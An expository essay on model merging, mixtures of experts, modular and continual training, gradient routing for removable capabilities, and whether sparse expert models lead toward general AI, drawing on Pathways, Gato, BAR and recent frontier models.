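Model merging dispenses with the router. Several teams fine-tune copies of one model with weights θ₀, and the difference between a team's final weights and θ₀ is its task vector, τᵢ. The simplest merged model is

θ = θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + …

usually with each vector scaled down. It has the size and running cost of a single model, but all the changes now act on every input.

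Separately trained changes to a model can fail when added together, as an example with two weights shows. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A has the input (1, 0), task B has the input (1, 1), and the correct output for both is 1. Fine-tuning on A changes the weights by (1, 0), and fine-tuning on B changes them by (0.5, 0.5). Each change alone gives the correct output on its own task. Their sum, (1.5, 0.5), gives 1.5 on A's input and 2 on B's, because each change also affects the output on the other task's input and nothing in its training discouraged that.

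In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in image classifiers. A model fine-tuned to read house numbers in photographs was right 97.6 per cent of the time. Adding the full task vectors of seven other image tasks reduced this to 41.0 per cent.

Their remedy is to train each model a second time before merging, to keep its predictions on its own task and to move its predictions on the other tasks' inputs back towards the original model's. In the small example, A's change becomes (1, −1), which still gives 1 on A's input but gives 0 on B's, and B's change becomes (0, 1). The sum is (1, 0), which gives the right output on both inputs. With adapted task vectors from the other seven tasks added, the house-number model kept 94.9 per cent.

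The gain in language models was smaller. Ramesh and colleagues merged five Llama models, each specialised in one area: following instructions, code, maths, safety or multilingual reasoning. The specialists averaged 66.5 on their own tests. The best merged model without adaptation averaged 66.0, and the best with adaptation averaged 68.9. On 20 image tasks with a small network, the best adapted merge reached 84.3 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the specialists. The method needs no labels, but it works best with sample inputs from all the other tasks. A team can run the adaptation on its own only after it knows what the other teams are working on.

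When one organisation holds all the data, it can choose how to divide it. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, measured the gradients of 136 image-and-text tasks on the starting model and found the main directions in which they conflict. Their method, MERIT, puts tasks with opposing gradients into different groups, trains a copy of the model on each group, and averages the copies once at the end. With eight groups, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.0 over eight tests, compared with 54.3 for joint training and 54.5 for eight random groups.

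About four-fifths of MERIT's gain over joint training came from two of the eight tests. On one, which asks open-ended questions about pictures, joint training lowered the starting model's score from 53.2 to 41.9, while MERIT lowered it only to 52.0. Averaging may have helped here mainly by limiting the change, since the merged model stayed more than twice as close to the starting weights as the jointly trained one. Choi and Kim found smaller gains, of 0.5 and 0.6 points, in two models with 7 billion parameters. On text alone, MERIT was 0.8 points ahead of joint training but only 0.1 ahead of a random split.

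This kind of merging depends on the copies staying close together. Once merged, they can no longer be removed separately, because no part of the averaged model belongs to a single task.

### Adding skills one at a time

When a model learns skills in stages, training a new expert leaves the old ones unchanged, but the model can still lose old skills if the router stops selecting those experts. The router compares the experts' scores, so a new expert that scores 2.5 on a maths problem displaces an old one that scores 2.0, and the old expert goes unused on that problem. Training the router only on the new task encourages such scores.

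*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for a sequence of simple linear regression tasks, experts can specialise and reduce forgetting compared with a single model. The proof requires router updates to stop after enough training rounds, because otherwise the system does not settle. Adding experts lengthened the time to settle and did not necessarily improve the results.

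The most complete experiment with language models is BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), Ai2's extension of FlexOlmo to the later stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. The maths and code experts went through further pretraining on domain text, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

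FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the expert did not work for BAR. The tool-use expert has to learn new special tokens. It scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens could change. Reinforcement learning also required unfreezing the attention layers. BAR therefore unfreezes shared layers in stages, averages the resulting versions of those layers at the end, and trains a new router on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data from all domains.

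| Method | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Further training in sequence | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining, later stages only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
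| Retraining, including domain pretraining | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning. Averaging the weights of separately trained dense models gave 36.9 without the domain pretraining and 6.5 with it. The pretraining had moved the copies' weights too far apart, and MERIT relies on them being close.

The model mostly kept its earlier skills as Morrison and colleagues added the experts one by one. Its maths score was 57.9 with the maths expert alone and 56.2 after three more had joined. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the other scores by less than 2. The amount of training also grows more slowly than with full retraining. Adding four skills one at a time takes four rounds of expert training, while retraining on everything after each addition means training on one domain, then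 two, three and four, or ten domains' worth of training in all.

The claim that existing abilities do not degrade is too strong, however. The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, even though the original feed-forward networks were still in the model as a frozen expert. Full retraining also reduced chat ability, but only about half as much. The averaged shared layers and competition from the new experts are both possible causes.

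BAR also runs all five experts on every token, so each new skill makes the model slower as well as larger. The overall score was 48.2 with four experts running, but only 38.8 with two. Morrison and colleagues prevent the router from forgetting by retraining it on examples from every domain, which requires keeping some old data that a continuously learning system might not have. If the starting model needs replacing, all the experts have to be trained again.

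### Confining a capability to a removable part

Some developers want to be able to remove a dangerous capability, such as detailed knowledge of viruses, and storing it in separate experts might let them. Wang and colleagues propose that EMO's groups for gambling or biomedical text could be switched off for some users, but they have not tested this. Some of the relevant knowledge may also be in the shared layers or in other groups. Being able to remove experts could also be a risk, because anyone with the weights could delete a safety expert like BAR's.

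Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to confine a capability to a part of the network that the developer chooses in advance. The developer also labels some of the training data. When the model trains on labelled text, a mask blocks some or all of the gradient to the other weights, so the text mainly changes the chosen part. After training, the developer deletes that part to remove the capability. The whole network runs on every input during training, and the developer chooses which weights learn from which data. In a mixture of experts, the router determines both which weights run and which learn.

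Cloud and colleagues used the method to remove a topic from a small model trained on children's stories and knowledge of virology from a larger model. It worked even when they had labelled only part of the relevant text. Once a region has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to activate it and train it further. This is the main advantage over filtering the training data, where every document the filter misses trains the whole model.

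Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version in 2025, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed one language from a model trained on bilingual stories, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the data labels were wrong, their method removed more of the target than data filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. The removal was also hard to reverse. Relearning biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. These models were far smaller than current commercial ones. Biology also shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with medicine and chemistry, so a developer who deletes it would probably lose some of those subjects too.

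## Does this design lead towards general artificial intelligence?

General artificial intelligence has no agreed definition, but most accounts involve two abilities: doing many different kinds of task, and quickly learning tasks that were not part of the training. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis that training can produce an agent that is capable at a large number of tasks, and that a little extra data can then adapt it to many more. A sparse mixture is an obvious candidate for handling many kinds of task, because it can store many parameters and use only a few of them at a time. It is less obvious why the design should help a model learn new tasks.

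### Google's Pathways proposal

Jeff Dean made the best-known case for the design in Google's *Introducing Pathways* in 2021. Dean, who was one of Shazeer's co-authors in 2017 and is now Google's chief scientist, saw three faults in the AI models of the time.

Most neural networks did only one thing. Developers trained a new network from random numbers for each problem, so it could not use what earlier networks had learned. Dean wanted one model that could do "thousands or millions of things" and learn new skills faster by combining ones it already had. For example, a model that had learned to predict the height of land from aerial photographs could use that skill to predict how flood water would flow.

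Most models also took in only one kind of data. Dean wanted a model to have the same internal response to the word "leopard", the sound of someone saying it and a video of a leopard running. And most models were dense, meaning they used the whole network for every task. In his design, a task would activate only a small path through the network, and the model would learn which parts were good at which tasks.

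Pathways is also the name of the software that Google built for such models. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pathways* that most training software made every processor run the same program in lockstep. Engineers had managed to fit mixtures of experts into this scheme if all the experts were alike, but it suited irregular models badly. The new software uses one central controller that can give each processor different work and send data between any of them. On ordinary models, it kept 2,048 of Google's processors almost fully busy, as the best existing systems did, so the flexibility reduced speed only slightly.

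### How far does the comparison with the brain hold?

Dean supported sparse activation by comparing it with the brain, which has nearly a hundred billion neurons but uses only a small fraction of them to read a sentence. In a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he added that this is partly why the brain needs only about 20 watts, and that the part used for Shakespeare's poetry is not active while a person worries about a reversing garbage truck. He called these "weak biological analogies", and they only partly fit existing mixtures of experts.

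Sparse mixtures of experts save energy, but less than Google's comparison with dense models suggests. Google stated that GShard and the Switch Transformer used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size. But a dense model of equal quality would be smaller and so use less energy, and a service that handles many requests together keeps nearly all the experts in use.

The specialisation also differs. Dean had in mind regions that are good at different tasks, whereas routers divide tokens mainly by word, language and type of input. This is almost the reverse of the leopard example, although the layers that all tokens share may still represent the concept of a leopard in the same way whatever the input.

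Reed and colleagues instead saw the brain as a reason to use a single network for every kind of input, and the network they built had no experts. They cite the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that columns of neurons in the cortex work in much the same way whether they serve vision, hearing or movement. They also cite devices that turn a camera's picture into electrical signals on a blind person's tongue. The visual cortex learns to interpret these signals, giving the person a form of sight.

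The two lessons are compatible, since parts that start out alike can specialise, as the experts in a mixture do. But that means we cannot tell from the comparison whether specialised parts make a brain general or are only a by-product of a general learning process.

### Eight tasks in one model

Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues tried a small version of the idea four years before Dean's proposal, in *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017). Shazeer was among them, and their MultiModel used his sparse layers. It learned eight tasks: recognising speech, classifying photographs, captioning photographs, parsing English sentences into grammatical trees, and translating in four directions. Small separate networks converted text, images and sound into a common form, and a shared body did most of the processing. The body had two sparse layers with 240 experts each, four of which ran at a time. Each output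 began with a command, such as "To-English", that specified the task.

For four of the tasks, Kaiser and colleagues published the accuracy of the joint model and of models trained on one task each:

| Task | Trained on all eight tasks | Trained on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Speech recognition | 41% | 23% |
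| Parsing | 98% | 97% |

Joint training hardly changed the results on tasks with plenty of data and greatly improved speech recognition, which had little data. However, the joint model had 240 experts per layer and the single-task models had 60, so the gain in speech recognition could come from the other tasks, the extra parameters, or both.

More surprisingly, in a smaller test, adding ImageNet photographs to the training slightly improved parsing accuracy. The model produced a completely correct tree for 11.7 per cent of sentences when trained on parsing alone, 12.7 per cent with ImageNet added, and 14.5 per cent with all eight tasks. Photographs contain no grammar, so Kaiser and colleagues suggested that the two tasks share some basic computations. A gain of one percentage point is weak evidence for this, but it is the kind of transfer that Dean later hoped for.

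MultiModel handled many tasks but was not very good at any one of them. It scored 21.2 BLEU from English to German and 30.5 from English to French. The best systems, sparse models that Shazeer and colleagues had each trained on a single language pair, scored 26.0 and 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time on tuning MultiModel and expected the gap to shrink.

They also trained the network without its sparse layers. Accuracy fell from 76 to 74 per cent on English to French and from 67 to 66 per cent on ImageNet. Removing attention reduced translation accuracy more, to 72 per cent. The full network's ImageNet score is the same as that of the separately trained model, so this test probably concerned one task at a time. If so, it shows that experts help a little with each task, but not whether they helped the eight tasks to share a network.

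### General models without experts

The next well-known attempts were dense. Reed and colleagues built Gato, an agent with 1.2 billion parameters that used all of them on every token. They turned its data into a single stream of tokens made up of words, small squares of images, button presses, and the positions of a robot's joints rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Gato learned to predict the next word or action in recordings, most of which came from specialist agents. The same weights could caption a photograph, play a video game or stack blocks with a robot arm.

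Unlike MultiModel, Gato received no command that named the task. Reed and colleagues began a quarter of its training sequences with part of another recording of the same task, and the network had to infer from it what to do. The task was therefore specified by the content of the input, as it is when someone gives a chatbot an instruction.

Gato learned 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, it scored over half as well as the specialist whose recordings it had learned to imitate, on a scale where random play scores zero. It reached the level of an average human in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari did so in 44. At this size, therefore, learning many kinds of task made the network worse at Atari. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and among the three sizes they tried, larger versions did consistently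 better.

The results on new tasks were mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of examples of each. For two of them, balancing a pole and assembling parts with a simulated arm, earlier training on all the data worked best. For a task in a simulated 3D world, earlier training on similar tasks alone was enough. For the Atari game of boxing, earlier training did not help, and a network that started from random numbers seemed to do better. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looked too different from everything else.

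Gato's earlier training helped a lot on a real robot. In that training data, the only stacking robots did was of a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts. But this required changing Gato's weights. Including an example of a new task in its input made no significant difference, partly because it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time.

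Google's PaLM (Pathways Language Model), also from 2022, was general within language. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of transformers, describes it as a typical transformer with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens and meant for hundreds of language tasks. Google trained PaLM with the Pathways software, and it was the first large model to carry the Pathways name, but it was dense and lacked the sparse activation that Dean had proposed a year earlier.

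### Gemini and the models of 2026

Google returned to mixtures of experts in 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Dean has described as one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts that takes in text, images, sound and video, and lists Pathways among the software used to train it. This broadly matches what Dean asked for, which was one model that handles many tasks and several kinds of input and activates only part of itself. The card does not give the number of parameters or experts.

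Smaller models can now process several types of input with fewer specialized components than MultiModel needed. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, takes in raw sound and image patches directly, without the separate encoders that the other versions use.

Current models are far broader than anything available when Dean wrote his proposal, and much better at unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills. It also reports 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer,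 the model scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 claims advances in coding, office work and new mathematical and scientific reasoning.

The ARC-AGI-3 score matters most for the second half of the definition, because solving such a puzzle requires learning during the test. Gato could not do this from its input alone. But the model's weights do not change while it works, so it loses what it learns unless that information stays in the input or the developer uses it in later training.

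Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this progress is due to experts. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions neither the architecture nor the size. ApX's *Claude Fable 5*, an entry in a public database of models, lists both as undisclosed. Huxiu relays an industry estimate, reported by the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters, and a rumour that Astra is a mixture of experts with about 10 trillion. Both figures are guesses by outsiders. Google discloses the architecture type for Gemini 3 Pro but not the size, while Moonshot and DeepSeek publish both for their open models. The best evidence that a sparse mixture can be highly general therefore comes from Gemini 3 Pro and strong open models such as Kimi K3.

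### What Dean and Shazeer found missing

Dean regarded Gemini as an unfinished version of his idea. In a 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Shazeer discussed what current mixtures lack.

Dean's first complaint was that the structure is too regular. All the experts are the same size, and the paths through them "merge back together very fast". Each layer adds up its experts' outputs, and the next router uses the sum to choose experts again. The model therefore has no separate branches that run through many layers, such as one for mathematics and another for pictures of cats.

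The experts are the same size because processors that work in step have to wait for the slowest. Dean would like some paths to use 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as others, and some to run through many layers while others skip them. The system would then have to move requests through the model at different speeds, which he expects to be easier when the model is in use than during training. He designed the Pathways software partly for this. Google trains its Gemini models with Pathways, but he said it did not yet use some of these abilities.

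He also objected to how developers build models. A large team chooses one mixture of data and then runs a single long training process. Adding more text in other languages may leave less room for code, so the model gets better at those languages and worse at code. Dean would rather let a small group that cares about the languages of Southeast Asia, for example, prepare its own data, train a module and attach it to the larger model. A hundred teams could then work at once. Some modules could be private to one company or person, and others could use data that Google is allowed to use in only one of its products.

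Dean also described a model that never stops growing. Each module would have a large and a small version, and the system would continually train the small one to imitate the large one, a process called distillation. Once the small version had learned enough, the system would delete the large one and use the space for new capacity, which would learn what the small version still lacked. Heavily used modules would have several copies, while a rarely used one, such as Dean's example of an expert on Tahitian dance, could be kept in slower memory. Connections would be dense within a chip and progressively sparser between chips, buildings and cities, so that only the most important information travelled far. For everyday use, engineers could distil the whole model into a smaller, faster one.

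When asked what stood in the way, Dean said that this would be a very different way of working from the one that produces Gemini, and that Google would first need evidence that it is better. He did not name a technical barrier. In the Sequoia Capital interview he gave a second reason, that present methods are "incredibly effective", which makes them hard to abandon.

Shazeer gave a scientific reason for training each model from scratch. Researchers find out which ideas work by comparing two complete training runs that differ in one respect. If a hundred teams have been adding to a model for years, a change might help only because of something another team added earlier. Dean answered that researchers could freeze one version of the model, swap one module and compare the two versions. Shazeer agreed that this might even speed up research, since training one module costs much less than training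 a whole model.

Later experiments support part of that answer. In Ai2's BAR, researchers replaced one expert with little effect on the model's other skills. But BAR and FlexOlmo use only a handful of experts, and BAR's modules were not fully independent. In Dean's model, hundreds of modules of unequal size would have to work together while constantly changing, and nobody has published anything close to that.

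Other methods already provide some of the flexibility that Dean wants. He argued that a hard problem should get thousands of times as much computation as an easy one. A model that reasons step by step does this by writing more tokens before it answers a hard problem, even if each token takes the same amount of computation.

### Can one model learn very many tasks?

The argument that sparse mixtures could lead to general intelligence depends on three separate claims: that one model can learn very many tasks, that sparsity keeps the computation manageable, and that the model is general because its subnetworks learn to divide the work.

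There is now little doubt that one model can learn very many tasks. When Kaiser and colleagues began, they knew of networks that learned several tasks of one kind, such as translation between several languages, but of no competitive model that combined speech, images and text. Today a single model writes software, solves research problems in mathematics and operates a computer.

Interference still occurs. Gato did worse than a specialist model of its own size on 21 Atari games, and learning later skills in the wrong order can still destroy some of them. But more parameters, better mixtures of data or more careful training have mostly made these losses manageable.

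The evidence for this claim says nothing in favour of experts, though. Gato and PaLM were dense, and both were general for their time.

### Does sparsity make such a model affordable?

Sparsity reduces the computation a broad model needs per token. Gemma 4 is a useful example because the same company released a sparse and a dense model of similar total size. The sparse model uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token, according to Raschka in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The dense model uses all of its 31 billion.

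| Test | Dense, 31 billion active | Sparse, 3.8 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 82.3 |

The sparse model scores two or three points lower than the dense model and uses about an eighth as many parameters on each token. It still needs most of the memory that the dense model needs. The two models also differ in total size and perhaps in training, so the table does not measure the effect of sparsity alone, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large reduction in parameters used per token.

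Dean told Sequoia Capital that early work with 2,048 experts had made models 10 to 100 times as efficient for a given amount of training computation. The more systematic measurements in *Towards Greater Leverage* point to a factor of about seven, and possibly less for reasoning. Even this smaller gain can determine whether a company can train a model.

Sparsely gated experts save computation, but learning new tasks quickly mostly means learning them from little data. Shazeer estimated that a person has seen about a billion tokens. The Marin project's sparse model trained on 18 trillion, about 18,000 times as many. Experts help a model learn more from the same text, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

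### Does the division of labour make it general?

This is the most distinctive of the three claims and has the least support. Dean said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a mixture activates some parts because "this is a math-oriented thing" and leaves the part that understands cat images inactive. Shazeer recalled that the experts of 2017 were easy to interpret, and that one received words for cylindrical objects. But an expert for such words is very different from an expert in mathematics, and later studies found that most experts handle a mix of unrelated patterns.

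A division of labour could still matter even if people cannot name the parts, and Dean doubts that anyone needs to understand each expert as long as the whole model works. The more serious problem is that how the work is divided seems to matter so little. Roller and colleagues' fixed table did about as well as a learned router, which suggests that experts help mainly by adding parameters. The dense version of Gemma 4, which has no experts, does slightly better than the sparse version on all three tests.

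The weak specialisation of experts in existing mixtures counts against the claim that specialisation makes these models general, but it does not show that a more thorough division would be useless. First, better divisions may exist than the ones routers learn today. Some experts do have necessary roles, such as the groups that Qwen3 needs to answer in French, and in artificial tasks with a known structure, a correct division helped but ordinary training failed to find it. Second, Dean's proposal concerns a kind of model that nobody has built, with long separate branches and parts of very unequal size.

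### Scale, data and a common objective

If the experts' division of labour does not make models general, generality may instead come from scale, varied data and a single objective. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the classic case for this view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that general methods able to use more computation have repeatedly overtaken those programs. Reed and colleagues cited the essay as a reason to build Gato, with the qualification that generic models win "eventually".

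Shazeer argued that the training objective, predicting the next word, is simple to state and comes with almost unlimited data, yet predicting it perfectly would require nearly every kind of knowledge and reasoning. To predict the last line of a proof, for example, a model has to follow the proof. On this view, a large enough model has to acquire general abilities to keep improving at this one task, so nobody has to design them in.

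The history of general models fits this account well. Gato improved with size, and PaLM needed only a large transformer and a great deal of text. The account also explains why sparse mixtures succeed, since they make a model larger with little extra computation. Sutton's argument is therefore compatible with sparsity itself. It counts more heavily against modules that people define in advance, such as Dean's teams for particular languages. In the BAR experiments, full retraining on all the data still did slightly better overall than adding modules.

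Scale has not removed every trade-off, as Dean's example of code and other languages shows. He also doubts that predicting the next token is the best objective. People read a chapter and then try to answer questions about it, and small children learn about gravity by dropping things. He would like models to learn partly by acting and observing the results. Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, already does this to some extent. So the strongest models get their abilities from more than one objective, though each stage still trains one shared network.

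### Modules with different functions

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argued for a different kind of division in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His proposed system would have separate modules for perception, predicting what will happen next in the world, rating how good or bad a situation is, memory, and proposing actions, plus one that sets up the others for the task at hand. To plan, the system would try out actions in its internal model of the world and choose those with the best predicted outcome.

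The best argument for this view is that such jobs differ in kind and so need different training signals. A module that predicts what a falling cup will do has to be right about the world, while one that rates outcomes has to reflect the system's goals. The experts in a sparse layer cannot divide the work this way because they have the same structure, sit at the same point in the network and learn from the same loss. A system with a separate model of the world could also apply it to a new goal without relearning everything, which is the second half of the definition of generality.

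The progress of ordinary language models weakens LeCun's argument that separate modules, such as a planner and a model of the world, are necessary. Kimi K3 writes programs, runs commands and corrects its errors without these modules, although parts of its network may have learned to do similar work. The argument is stronger for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, where data is scarcer, mistakes are harder to undo, and text is a poor substitute for experience.

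### Systems of several models

General intelligence might also come from several models that work together. At Sequoia's event, an audience member asked Dean whether future AI would be one large model or many smaller ones, and he described his sparse, growing model in reply. Yet a system of separate models already has many of the properties he wants. One model can be a thousand times larger than another. Separate teams can develop the models, and an engineer can replace one without changing the others. A simple program can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. People can also read the text that the models exchange, unlike the numbers that experts send to the next layer.

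Companies are building such systems. According to Huxiu, OpenAI listed coordinating sub-agents among the core functions of its Agents API, a service for building AI agents, when it released the API in September 2026. In a long task, one agent may search for information while others write code or check the results. Dean expects people to manage teams of 50 virtual agents and to answer the agents' questions about difficult choices.

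However, separate models have to put what they know into words, which limits how much they can share, and they usually aren't trained together. Two experts in a layer, by contrast, each contribute thousands of numbers to a shared result, and training adjusts both according to how good that result is. The agents in a team are also often copies of one model with different instructions. Such a team can work faster, hold more information at once and catch more mistakes, but each member already has to be general.
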